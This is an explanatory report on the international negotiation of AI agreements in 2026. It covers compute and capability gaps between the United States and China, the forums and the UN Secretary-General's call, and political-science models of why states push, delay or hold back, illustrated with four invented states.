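# How states negotiate international AI agreements: pushing ahead, delaying, holding back and finding partners

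## What is being negotiated, and by whom

International AI agreements are commitments between governments about how companies and states build, test and use artificial intelligence. They range from statements of principle that nobody enforces to proposals for inspectors who would check how much computing power a country's data centres hold. Governments have worked on them at the United Nations, at a series of summits and in smaller groups. By 2026, much of the argument was about the most powerful systems and whether people could keep control of them.

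Most of the governments asking for rules on those systems were not the ones whose companies build them. In September 2026, twenty countries and the European Union, including Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The United States, China and India did not sign, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express. Around the same time, an adviser to the American president told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected any centralised international control of AI. By late November, eighteen heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, a set of AI security principles that France promotes, according to the dpa-AFX news agency report *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

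Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is ordinary now. A leading state is one whose firms build frontier AI, which currently means the United States and China. A middle power has diplomatic or economic weight but does not lead in frontier AI. Examples include Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and India. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, also counts Australia, South Korea and the EU as middle powers.

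ECFR judged early in 2026 that most middle powers had little interest in joint rules and put innovation first in their national strategies. Canada and Australia, both on its list, later signed the September statement.

### Who builds frontier AI

Computing power is the easiest part of the frontier to count, because it consists of chips that cross borders and sit in buildings. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate that about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a UN scientific panel put the shares at roughly 75% and 15%, counting only the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. On either measure, all other countries together have roughly a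 tenth to a fifth.

Ownership of AI chips is a separate question from their location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the Chinese-owned share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than the share of any one of the largest American cloud companies. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip) into China by then, roughly a third of the country's total computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world total at the same date. An international limit on computing power would therefore first affect a handful of firms under American law.

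China looks much stronger in a count of models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Hong Kong. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as technical advance, historical importance and citations, so "notable" is a wider class than "frontier". A country also gets credit for a model if even one of its authors works there. The count shows that China has a broad industry, but it doesn't measure how good the best Chinese models are.

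Researchers usually measure how far Chinese AI models trail American ones by counting the months before a Chinese model matches what the best American model could already do. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of what models can do, every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025, so the average is about a year old.

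Some later estimates are higher than this and others are lower. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. In June the Chinese company Zhipu announced GLM 5.2, which was comparable to a Western model about four months old, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that the next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber skills. On 3 December Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured a lag of 93 days for another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

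Part of this spread comes from the choice of test. The Hindustan Times article describes work by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Anyone can read the questions on public tests, and Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese laboratories prepare their models for those questions, possibly without meaning to.

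Gaps in points are even harder to interpret. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models only 3% behind American ones. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the underlying scores as 81.1 against 83.4 on a single benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that on a different index, in late November, the top Chinese model scored 47 and the top American one 65. It also reports that the lag could grow to nine months because American officials have tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American companies have made their models harder to copy.

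The evidence suggests that Chinese models are three to nine months behind American ones, and the private tests are a reason to favour the upper half of that range. The US lead itself is not in doubt. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models behind. But published tests of this kind compare released models, and the systems that companies keep in-house may compare differently.

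### What an agreement can contain

"Rules for AI" can mean several different things, and a government that welcomes one may refuse the next.

The mildest kind of agreement is a set of shared principles. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has adopted some, UNESCO has issued recommendations, and most AI summits end in a declaration. The Indian Express column describes such texts as "vocabulary without obligation". A government can usually sign one without changing anything at home.

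Even so, principles can take a long time to agree. The same column gives the example of the UN's expert group on cyber security, which first met in 2004 and produced 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour in 2015. The next round of talks deadlocked over self-defence and the law of war. States then split the work between a Russian-sponsored group and an American-backed one, and in 2021 both reaffirmed the same 11 norms. The permanent UN body that followed still cannot bind anyone. The columnist thinks the norms mattered anyway, because they gave states a common language and a habit of consulting each other, but doubts that states will have ten years to do the same for AI.

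Testing and incident reporting are more demanding. Under a testing rule, a developer lets outsiders examine a model before release, perhaps only if the model exceeds an agreed capability threshold. Under a reporting rule, a company or government tells others when something has gone seriously wrong. Some of this already happens inside the United States. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, and Tanner and colleagues stress that the order rules out any mandatory licence. CAISI also has agreements with five American developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. An international version would be a bigger concession than the domestic one, because foreign officials would learn what the models can do and where they failed.

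Binding limits on development go further. They could cap the computing power used to train a single model, or ban building systems with certain abilities. Such limits are a greater burden than paperwork and delay, because a company gives up a product it could have built and its government gives up any economic or military advantage the product would have brought.

Verification is how the parties check on each other. The Indian Express column proposes a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The new body would cover only the most capable AI systems and rely on monitoring computing power. Its inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are used for. A leading state might have to let them into data centres that also serve its armed forces or intelligence services.

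The commitments on this list demand more of a state roughly in order, from principles to testing to limits to limits that others can verify. The order is only approximate because a testing rule that can block a release might hurt a company more than a ceiling so high that nobody will reach it soon. Verification also affects the value of the other commitments, since a state that keeps to an unverified limit accepts all of its restrictions but cannot tell whether its rival is doing the same.

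Many governments want help getting AI, so negotiators in the larger forums are bargaining over who gets the technology as well as how to control it. Before the UN's first global meeting on AI in July 2026, the organisers gathered over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access to the technology) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

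### Where governments negotiate

No forum can bind the United States or China without that state's consent. The forums differ in how many other states have a say and in how much effect an agreed text has.

All 193 UN members can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created and first met in Geneva in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched it in September 2025 with the stated goals of safe and trustworthy systems, national rules that work together, and open innovation, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. The Dialogue is a place for discussion and cannot impose obligations. Its second session, in New York in May 2027, is the last under its present mandate. Participants raised this limit at the discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise.

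A 40-member scientific panel with a three-year remit supplies the Dialogue with evidence. Its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the panel's work. If member states wanted to go further, the General Assembly could pass a resolution by majority vote, but on a matter like this the resolution would only be a recommendation. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China each hold a veto there.

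The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and reached India in February 2026. The host leads the preparatory talks on a declaration. Each government then decides whether to sign it and faces no penalty for declining.

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, including the United States, that works by consensus. At its June 2026 summit in Évian, France, leaders had a working lunch with executives from technology companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also adopted nine declarations, one of which called for a safer digital space for minors. In May the group had updated the reporting framework of its Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies describe how they manage AI risks. The leaders did not mention it in their texts.

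The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, along with India, Brazil, South Africa and others. It too decides by consensus, so either leading state can block a sentence it dislikes, and the result is a political declaration without legal force.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drafted a legally binding treaty on AI. Its ministers can adopt a treaty text by a two-thirds majority, but the treaty then binds only the states that ratify it.

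The United States and China also negotiate directly. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned a dedicated dialogue for November 2026, according to The Indian Express.

Each leading state has also formed its own group. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional seat in Shanghai. The American counterpart, Pax Silica, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, where 34 other nations joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Chinese officials present their organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and Pax Silica concerns the supply of chips, AI and rare earths, so neither is mainly about restraining frontier AI. Both states are active in AI diplomacy but have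 stayed out of the September call.

### The Secretary-General's call

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight. The quoted wording comes from The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

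Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that Guterres suggested common safety standards, a system for evaluating risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight as a possible first step. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds comparable assessments, shared terminology, lessons from serious incidents and more capacity for countries to test AI in their own conditions. Neither account includes a limit on how capable an AI system may become.

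By the close of the summit, the request had softened to a call from Bridgetown for member states to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX. A Secretary-General can urge governments to negotiate but cannot make them, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to follow up. The Global Dialogue meets in May 2027, about halfway through the year that Guterres allowed.

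## What a rule costs each state

The result of those talks would affect some governments more than others. A rule on outside testing would change little in a country that already requires such tests. Elsewhere it could mean new laws, lost sales and a smaller lead over a military rival. Political scientists who studied environmental policy built two schemes for predicting which side a government takes when a rule affects countries unequally. No published study has tested either scheme on frontier AI, so using them here is an analogy, and it is weaker in some places than in others.

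### Adaptation cost

Adaptation cost is what a state would lose or spend in changing its laws, industry and security policy to comply with an international rule, compared with what it would have done without the rule. If a government already makes AI companies pay for outside tests and intends to continue, the adaptation cost includes only what the rule adds, such as a second set of paperwork or a stricter pass mark.

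Small drafting choices can therefore change how much a rule costs a state. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required European states to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels. Britain objected to the base year because it would easily have met the target if cuts had been counted from the early 1970s, as Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta note in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994).

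Adaptation cost has three parts: legal and administrative cost, lost industrial income, and lost security advantage.

Legal and administrative cost covers drafting statutes, hiring staff and setting up an office that can examine a model. It depends on the gap between the new rule and existing national policy, which the political scientist Tanja Börzel calls "policy misfit". A rule can clash with a country's goals, standards, policy instruments or whole approach to a problem (Börzel 2003, *How the European Union Interacts with its Member States*). Two governments that want the same tests can therefore face different legal costs. The federal testing scheme in the United States is voluntary, so a treaty that made identical tests compulsory would still require a change in American policy.

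Lost industrial income covers the sales companies lose, the investment that goes elsewhere and the profit on products that arrive late or never. The size of the loss depends heavily on whether foreign competitors face the same rule. A rule can even increase a country's industrial income. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, report that countries with pollution-control technology to sell favoured stricter international rules on both ozone and acid rain. A country with a strong AI testing industry might have the same motive.

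Lost security advantage is the military or intelligence lead that a state gives up by complying, along with any secrets that inspectors learn. Neither of the two schemes includes it, and it is hard to price. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's 1994 article expresses costs as a share of GDP to reflect each country's relative effort. That works for salaries and lost sales, but for a military lead, a government could at best estimate what it would have to spend on other weapons to restore the same position.

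### Exposure and capacity

Exposure is the harm a state expects if no rule is agreed, whether from accidents, misuse, or domination by a state with stronger AI. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta keep such harm separate from their cost figure. The distinction is useful because a government that thinks a rule too expensive might accept it with financial help, while one that sees no danger would first need persuading. A World Bank study, *Country Stakes in Climate Change Negotiations* (2012), similarly separates "source" from "impact" vulnerability to predict attitudes to carbon treaties.

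An AI rule can remove an advantage that one state holds and others fear. Under a cap on training, for example, a leading state would lose the military lead that worries its rivals and some of its neighbours.

Capacity is a state's ability to negotiate a rule and then enforce it. Börzel counts money, staff, expertise and coordination between ministries as part of it. In EU environmental policy, northern members such as Denmark, the Netherlands and Germany had strict laws and the officials to argue for them in Brussels. Greece, Spain, Portugal and Italy had neither, so they took rules that others had written and had the most to change once those rules passed.

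Size and votes explain less of this than one might expect. In Börzel's *Shaping and Taking EU Policies* (2003), administrative capacity, which includes low corruption and undivided responsibilities, mattered much more than voting weight or the number of domestic actors with a veto. Small states start at a disadvantage. When the EU had 27 members, 19 had fewer votes in the Council of Ministers than the average, and their smaller budgets bought less expertise, according to *The Influence of Small States in the EU*. But Sweden and Finland had a strong influence on the civilian side of EU security policy. *Applying the Concept of Europeanization to the Study of Foreign Policy* (Alecu de Flers and Müller, 2010) explains such cases by argument and persuasion, which need expertise more than votes.

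### Börzel's three strategies

EU law binds every member, so a government that opposed a rule must still change its own laws to match. Its companies and officials will blame it for the expense. If it fails to comply, the European Commission can take it to court. Börzel argues that governments therefore try to get their own rules adopted across the EU, which is called uploading. Putting the agreed rule into national law is called downloading.

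A government that successfully uploads its rules has little to change at home, and its companies no longer compete against firms with laxer rules. It may also get help with a problem that it cannot solve alone, such as pollution from across the border. This last benefit is a reduction in exposure, which Börzel's scheme doesn't treat as a separate variable.

Every member has this incentive, but they cannot all succeed because their existing policies differ. Börzel (2002) gives the example of Britain pressing for open markets while France protects certain industries. The paper, *Member State Responses to Europeanization*, argues that a state's preferences and capacities together lead it to one of three strategies. Pushing ahead (pace-setting) means promoting a rule, usually one close to the state's own. Delaying (foot-dragging) means slowing or blocking a costly rule to prevent it, soften it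 or obtain compensation. Holding back (fence-sitting) means doing neither, but siding with either camp when that brings a gain.

By this logic, a state with strict laws and capable officials pushes ahead, while a state whose existing policies differ greatly from the proposed rule delays. A state has reason to hold back if it has no policy worth writing into the agreement and no great compliance cost to avoid.

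### Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's four types

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta rate each country high or low on its vulnerability to environmental damage and on its cost of abatement (reducing the pollution). These correspond to what this report calls exposure and the economic part of adaptation cost.

| | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

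Pushers want the strictest rules because they gain the most relative to what compliance costs them, while draggers want the weakest. Bystanders could comply cheaply but have little reason to care, and intermediates care a great deal but would find compliance expensive, so both favor rules between those extremes. These ratings can change. If a cheaper technology arrives, a dragger or an intermediate can accept a stricter rule.

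In 2002 the two researchers extended the table to cover what states do after an agreement is reached. They expect pushers that sign to comply fully or do more than the text requires. Draggers that sign would do little, because they sign to obtain resources from other countries or a say in the next agreement. Pushers that refuse to sign, perhaps because the text is too weak for their voters, would still carry out much of it voluntarily. These are hypotheses, but they give reason not to treat a signature as evidence of restraint.

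### Where the two schemes disagree

The schemes differ on a state that has strict rules at home but little to fear from the problem. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's table classifies it as a bystander. Börzel would expect it to push ahead, because its companies already bear the cost of strict rules and would like foreign competitors to bear it too. If Börzel is right, a government might campaign for an AI testing treaty even if it has little fear of AI.

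The table and Börzel's scheme also differ on a state with high exposure and high cost. In the table, such a state is an intermediate, which wants a rule of moderate strength. In Börzel's scheme, the misfit alone is enough to make it delay, however exposed it is. The table also leaves out capacity, so a country can count as a pusher even if it has three diplomats and no experts to send.

Börzel's scheme depends more on its original setting. An EU member uploads because it will otherwise have to download somebody else's rule, whereas a state that dislikes an AI treaty can stay out. EU foreign policy is closer to AI treaty-making because members decide mostly by consensus. Alecu de Flers and Müller find that the misfit explanation suits foreign policy less well because the pressure to adapt is weaker. Governments still upload there, some to put the weight of the whole EU behind a national aim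 and others to get cover for a risky policy such as sanctions. So states can still upload outside binding law, but the wish to save adaptation costs probably explains less of it.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's table seems the better starting point for AI negotiations, because it was designed for sovereign states that can refuse to sign. It leaves out capacity and the motive of a state that already has a law, both of which Börzel's work covers.

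### How well the predictions held up

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested their table on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Helsinki Protocol, which addresses acid rain. For ozone, they used skin cancer rates to measure vulnerability. For acid rain, they used maps of how much acid each country's ecosystems could absorb and estimates of what removing sulphur would cost each country. They then sorted countries into high and low groups by thresholds or averages and compared the table's predictions with what governments did.

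The predictions were largely right for ozone but less accurate for acid rain. There, the table explained the pushers' behavior, but the other three types of state behaved much alike, mostly passively. The acid rain data were also imperfect. The ecosystem maps dated from 1991, six years after the protocol, and the paper calls using them a second-best solution.

The ozone case also supported the claim about falling costs. West Germany announced an early phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals after its government concluded that substitutes were close to commercial use in nearly all applications.

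Climate change has been a harder test. Rowlands (1995), in *Explaining national climate change policies*, applied the table to 24 OECD countries. He measured vulnerability by sea-level rise and effects on farming, and cost by earlier estimates, projected energy needs and the scope for switching fuels. He then predicted whether each country would be proactive, passive or resistant, and 11 behaved as predicted. Random guessing among the three answers would get about eight right, and luck could easily explain the difference.

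In a larger test, Schuster's undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (2018), classified 116 countries and compared each prediction with the country's emissions pledge. The table was exactly right for 37 of them, or 32%, where guessing would give 25%. Schuster puts more weight on the 68% of countries that landed within one category of the prediction, but with four categories and his distribution of countries, random guessing would do so about 63% of the time.

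Schuster's measures are also rough. He used carbon emissions per dollar of GDP to stand for cost. He ranked pledges against each country's "fair share", counting emissions since 1850, and labelled the top quarter pushers. That method favours countries that industrialised late, which may be why China, a predicted dragger, came out as a pusher. When the two variables were taken separately, high vulnerability predicted the correct half of the scale 68% of the time and low vulnerability 61%. High and low cost were each right 51% of the time, no better than chance. I would not read this as proof that cost is unimportant, given how he measured it.

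Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, used negotiation records and interviews with negotiators to study the positions that governments took into the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009. A country's vulnerability to climate change, its power and whether it was a democracy were among the best predictors. But the study measured cooperation by closeness to the median position, so a state demanding far stricter rules than everyone else would count as uncooperative. It therefore supports the view that vulnerability matters, but doesn't show that vulnerable states push ahead. Democracies' positions also varied by issue. Under pressure from industry at home, they would not commit to large emission cuts, but they were more willing than other states to pay for cuts elsewhere.

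### Four imaginary states and two rules

A state can change type when the rule changes, even if its fears stay the same. Suppose four states are considering two rules. One requires outside testing of advanced models and obliges every member to set up a testing office. The other caps the computing power used to train any single model.

Alder is a leading state with frontier companies and armed forces that rely on them. Birch is a middle power with its own testing law but no frontier companies. Cedar is a middle power that hopes to build a frontier industry. Elm is a poor country that imports its AI and has a small civil service.

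The numbers below are invented. One point equals 0.1% of national income a year, and a cost of five points or more is high. Each cost is the sum of legal and administrative costs, lost industrial income and lost security advantage, in that order.

| State | Exposure | Cost of testing | Type | Cost of cap | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | Bystander | 1 + 6 + 9 = 16 | Dragger |
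| Birch | 8 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | Pusher | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | Pusher |
| Cedar | 7 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | Pusher | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 | Intermediate |
| Elm | 3 | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 | Dragger | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | Bystander |

Only Birch keeps the same type under both rules. Alder can accept testing but resists the cap, which would take away most of its military lead. Cedar campaigns beside Birch for testing but hesitates over the cap, because the cap would end its hopes of a frontier industry. Elm moves the other way, because a testing office is a heavy burden on its small budget, while a cap on models it was never going to train would have almost no effect on it.

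In Börzel's terms, Birch pushes ahead on both rules and Alder delays the cap. Elm has a motive to delay the testing rule but may lack the diplomats to do it, in which case it will probably hold back. Cedar could go either way on the cap.

Birch could cheaply remove Elm's objection by compensating it. If Elm's national income is $20 billion, its six points come to $120 million a year, which is 0.06 of a point for Birch, with an income of $2 trillion. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta argue that payments work best when they are small relative to the donor's wealth and large relative to the recipient's. But Alder's income is $20 trillion, so its 16 points come to $320 billion a year, far more than Birch could pay.

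The labels also depend on where the line between "high" and "low" falls. If "high" means above the average of the four states, the line for testing drops to 3.5 points and Alder becomes a dragger on both rules. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta acknowledge this weakness and say the table is least reliable when countries differ little.

The table also leaves out how much good a rule would do. Governments can disagree about whether testing works even when they agree about the danger and the expense. A state gains from a rule when *rE* > *C*, where *E* is its exposure, *r* is the share of that exposure the rule would remove, and *C* is its adaptation cost. If testing removes half of the danger, Cedar's benefit is 3.5 points and its adaptation cost is 3. If testing removes only a tenth, Cedar's benefit falls to 0.7, and even Birch loses slightly, with a benefit of 0.8 and an adaptation cost of 1.

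### Objections to the cost account

Governments act on the risks they perceive, which may differ from the risks they face. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept this criticism and include it in their explanation, adding that governments may also misjudge costs. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their forests had suffered. On this view, new information can turn a bystander into a pusher even if the danger hasn't changed.

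The reply is reasonable, but it makes the scheme harder to test. Researchers can't infer a government's fears from its negotiating position and then use those fears to explain the position. With skin cancer and dying forests, they could check the harm independently. There is no comparable statistic for exposure to frontier AI, and much of the feared harm has not happened yet. Researchers would need other evidence, such as intelligence assessments, budgets or what officials said before the talks began.

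Another objection is that leaders and domestic politics outweigh national cost. For *Comparative Analysis of Decision-making Processes of the Developed Countries*, Kawashima (1995) interviewed seven to thirteen people in each of five countries about the climate talks of 1988 to 1992. Political leadership was the main factor in the Netherlands and Germany, which led the talks. Britain and Japan came to agree mostly because of pressure from other countries. Economic cost was decisive only in the United States, which opposed binding targets. A single leader can also work against a rule. Britain's environment department was willing to sign the Helsinki Protocol, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it.

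Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that they meant their table as a first estimate of where countries will stand, and that anyone who adds variables should show that they explain substantially more. They agree with Rowlands that a fuller model of domestic politics could be added to it. Kawashima's sample is small, and she describes her results as intermediate. Still, a table that places 11 of 24 countries correctly leaves much for other variables to explain. An election could plausibly move a country from one AI strategy to another even if its costs did not change.

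The objection about security is the most serious one for AI, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, who wrote about pollution, have no reply to it. Power station filters cost a state about the same whatever its neighbours do, but the security it loses by giving up a military lead depends on whether its rival gives up the same thing. Alder's 16 points assume that its rival ignores the cap. If the rival also observed it, and Alder could confirm this, the security loss might fall from nine points to one and the industrial loss from six to two. Alder's total would then be four points, making it a bystander instead of a dragger.

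## When pushing ahead pays

Even if Alder and its rival would both follow a cap on training, someone has to draft the cap and persuade the two governments, and Alder gains little by going first. Birch is more likely to draft it, since it has little to lose under either rule.

Pushing ahead means promoting a rule abroad, so Birch's own testing law would not count by itself. A government can regulate its own companies strictly without asking other governments to do the same.

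### Leaders and pioneers

Liefferink and Wurzel (2016), in *Environmental leaders and pioneers*, distinguish two kinds of state that earlier researchers often treated as one. A leader tries to attract followers, while a pioneer adopts strict rules for its own reasons and doesn't much care whether anyone copies them. A pioneer may even avoid a common standard because slower partners could hold it back. Sweden wrote its chemicals policy for domestic reasons, but the policy still became a model for the EU's chemicals regulation. Sweden became a leader only later, when it promoted the policy during its talks on joining the EU.

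The two researchers rate how ambitious each state is at home and abroad. A state that is ambitious in both is a "pusher". (Here the word describes a state's conduct, whereas Sprinz and Vaahtoranta use it to describe a state's interests.) A state that makes demands abroad but does little at home is a "symbolic leader" and often offers "cost-free leadership".

There are two kinds of pusher. A constructive pusher acts first and hopes its example will persuade others. A conditional pusher carries out its own measures only if other states adopt similar ones, because it worries more about competition than about the problem. A leading state could plausibly be a conditional pusher on frontier AI, campaigning for a cap it would never adopt alone.

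Liefferink and Wurzel built this classification from existing studies and 15 interviews with officials, and they leave the testing of it to others.

### Four premises

The case for pushing ahead rests on four premises:

1. The state already has the rule at home, or can adopt it cheaply.
2. It has officials who can draft the rule and lobby for it.
3. When other states adopt the rule, a competitive disadvantage or a danger goes away.
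4. An early draft becomes the text that everyone else amends.

A state can still influence the text without a domestic rule that makes compliance easy, but if it succeeds, it will find it hard to do what it proposed. The United States got emissions trading into the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 over European opposition, and later failed to ratify the protocol. The Netherlands brokered the deal that divided the EU's Kyoto target among its members while showing little ambition at home. States that don't act on what they advocate lose credibility, and EU institutions sometimes pressure them into doing so. That pressure would probably be weaker under an AI treaty, which would not have the European Commission behind it.

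A state that wants to push ahead can't do so without expert officials. Expertise takes years to build, and other governments want it most while the agenda is still open. Denmark has few votes in the EU but shaped much of the EU's environmental agenda by getting in early. Germany could exert influence right up to the final vote. In the 1980s it wanted catalytic converters and unleaded petrol across the European Community. It had Europe's largest car industry and car market, and it got its legislation despite fierce initial opposition from France, Italy and Britain. Liefferink and Wurzel think that a country with Denmark's weight would have failed or needed far longer. On frontier AI, most middle powers are in Denmark's position, even those with large economies.

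If adoption abroad changes nothing for the state, it might as well be a pioneer. Birch benefits a little from every foreign company that submits to tests, even if many others refuse, but a cap that leaves out Alder removes almost none of the danger. If foreign governments sign a rule but don't enforce it, Birch's companies are at the same disadvantage as before.

The premise about early drafts is the least secure of the four. In its favour, Liefferink and Wurzel quote the political scientist Oran Young, who observed that negotiators can rarely work out new ideas during fast bargaining. A government that arrives with a finished text therefore has an advantage. But economic power matters more in the final phase, when states decide whether to adopt the text, and a powerful state that joins late may rewrite a small state's draft.

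A campaign can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed. If a rule removes a share *r* of a state's exposure *E* and costs *C* to adapt to, the state's net gain is *rE* − *C*. A campaign that costs *L* and raises the probability of agreement by *p* is worthwhile when *p*(*rE* − *C*) > *L*. Suppose a testing rule would remove half of Birch's eight points of exposure and cost one point to adapt to, for a net gain of three points. If Birch's campaign costs $100 million a year, or 0.05 of a point, it is worthwhile if it raises the probability of agreement by about 1.7 percentage points or more.

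The same calculation can rule out a campaign. Suppose Alder stays outside the cap, so the cap removes only a tenth of the danger. Birch would gain 0.8 points from the cap but lose two adapting to it, so it should not campaign for the cap, however likely the campaign is to succeed.

### Gruber and the power to go ahead alone

So far Alder has been free to ignore Birch's campaign and be no worse off. In *Ruling the World*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that states often lack that freedom. Some members of a voluntary arrangement end up worse off than before it existed, but they stay because the states that benefit would mostly carry on without them. Gruber calls this ability to carry on without others "go-it-alone power". His main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

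In an invented example, a state gets zero while no state has a rule. If a group adopts one, the state gets −5 outside the group and −2 inside. It will join voluntarily, but it would have preferred that the group had never formed. For this to work, the group must gain even if the outsider refuses, because otherwise the outsider can wait for it to give up. The outsider must also lose more by staying out than by joining.

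In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance credits Gruber with new insight into why states join. But he rejects Gruber's explanation for the decline of balancing, the practice of states combining against a stronger one. Balancing is a real possibility in AI, where a state that one group shuts out may find another willing to take it.

No group of middle powers has go-it-alone power over a cap on training. A cap that covered only them would not make them much safer, because they hold too little of the world's computing power, and the two leading states would lose nothing by staying out.

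The EU has a stronger case for pushing ahead with rules on products. It benefits from testing models sold in Europe whether or not the United States agrees, and a company that refuses the tests loses European customers. But this puts pressure on the company, and its government may prefer retaliating to signing a treaty.

The United States and China could probably impose an AI rule on other states if they acted together. If they agreed on a rule and withheld chips and models from anyone who refused it, few states could hold out for long. Neither can impose a rule that requires restraint by acting alone, because the other would keep building, and China is only months behind. This gives middle powers a reason to circulate a draft early. If the two leading states settle on a text by themselves, everyone else may have to choose between accepting it and being left out.

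### The EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and hoped that others would follow. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) describes this hope as one for a "Brussels effect", Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread through global markets and into foreign laws. The Act covers any company that places AI on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

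The market helps spread a state's rules without any diplomacy, so even a pioneer could benefit. Csernatoni doubts that the EU can rely on the market, partly because China has also written influential rules on auditing and disclosure. She concludes that the EU must promote its approach through bodies such as the OECD, the G7 and the UN. Unlike relying on the market, this promotion counts as pushing ahead.

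In 2026 the EU postponed part of the Act. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts will apply from August 2028. The official reason, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), is that technical standards came late and national authorities were not ready. The amendments also added bans, including one on certain sexual deepfakes.

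The EU kept the duties closest to frontier AI. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. A month later it confirmed that it had sent information requests to about 30 AI companies, according to UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, a Taiwanese report on the Act's difficulties. The postponement is therefore weaker evidence of the EU's position on frontier AI than the headlines suggested.

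It does cast doubt on the premise that the rule imposes little burden at home. In the same article, Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, says that some leading European start-ups keep their headquarters in Europe but train their models in the United States to get computing power and avoid legal uncertainty. His colleague Mario Mariniello fears that loosening the Act will leave Europe with neither a competitive industry nor an effective law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act regulates too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She and Mariniello want different things from the law, but both think the amendments failed to fix it.

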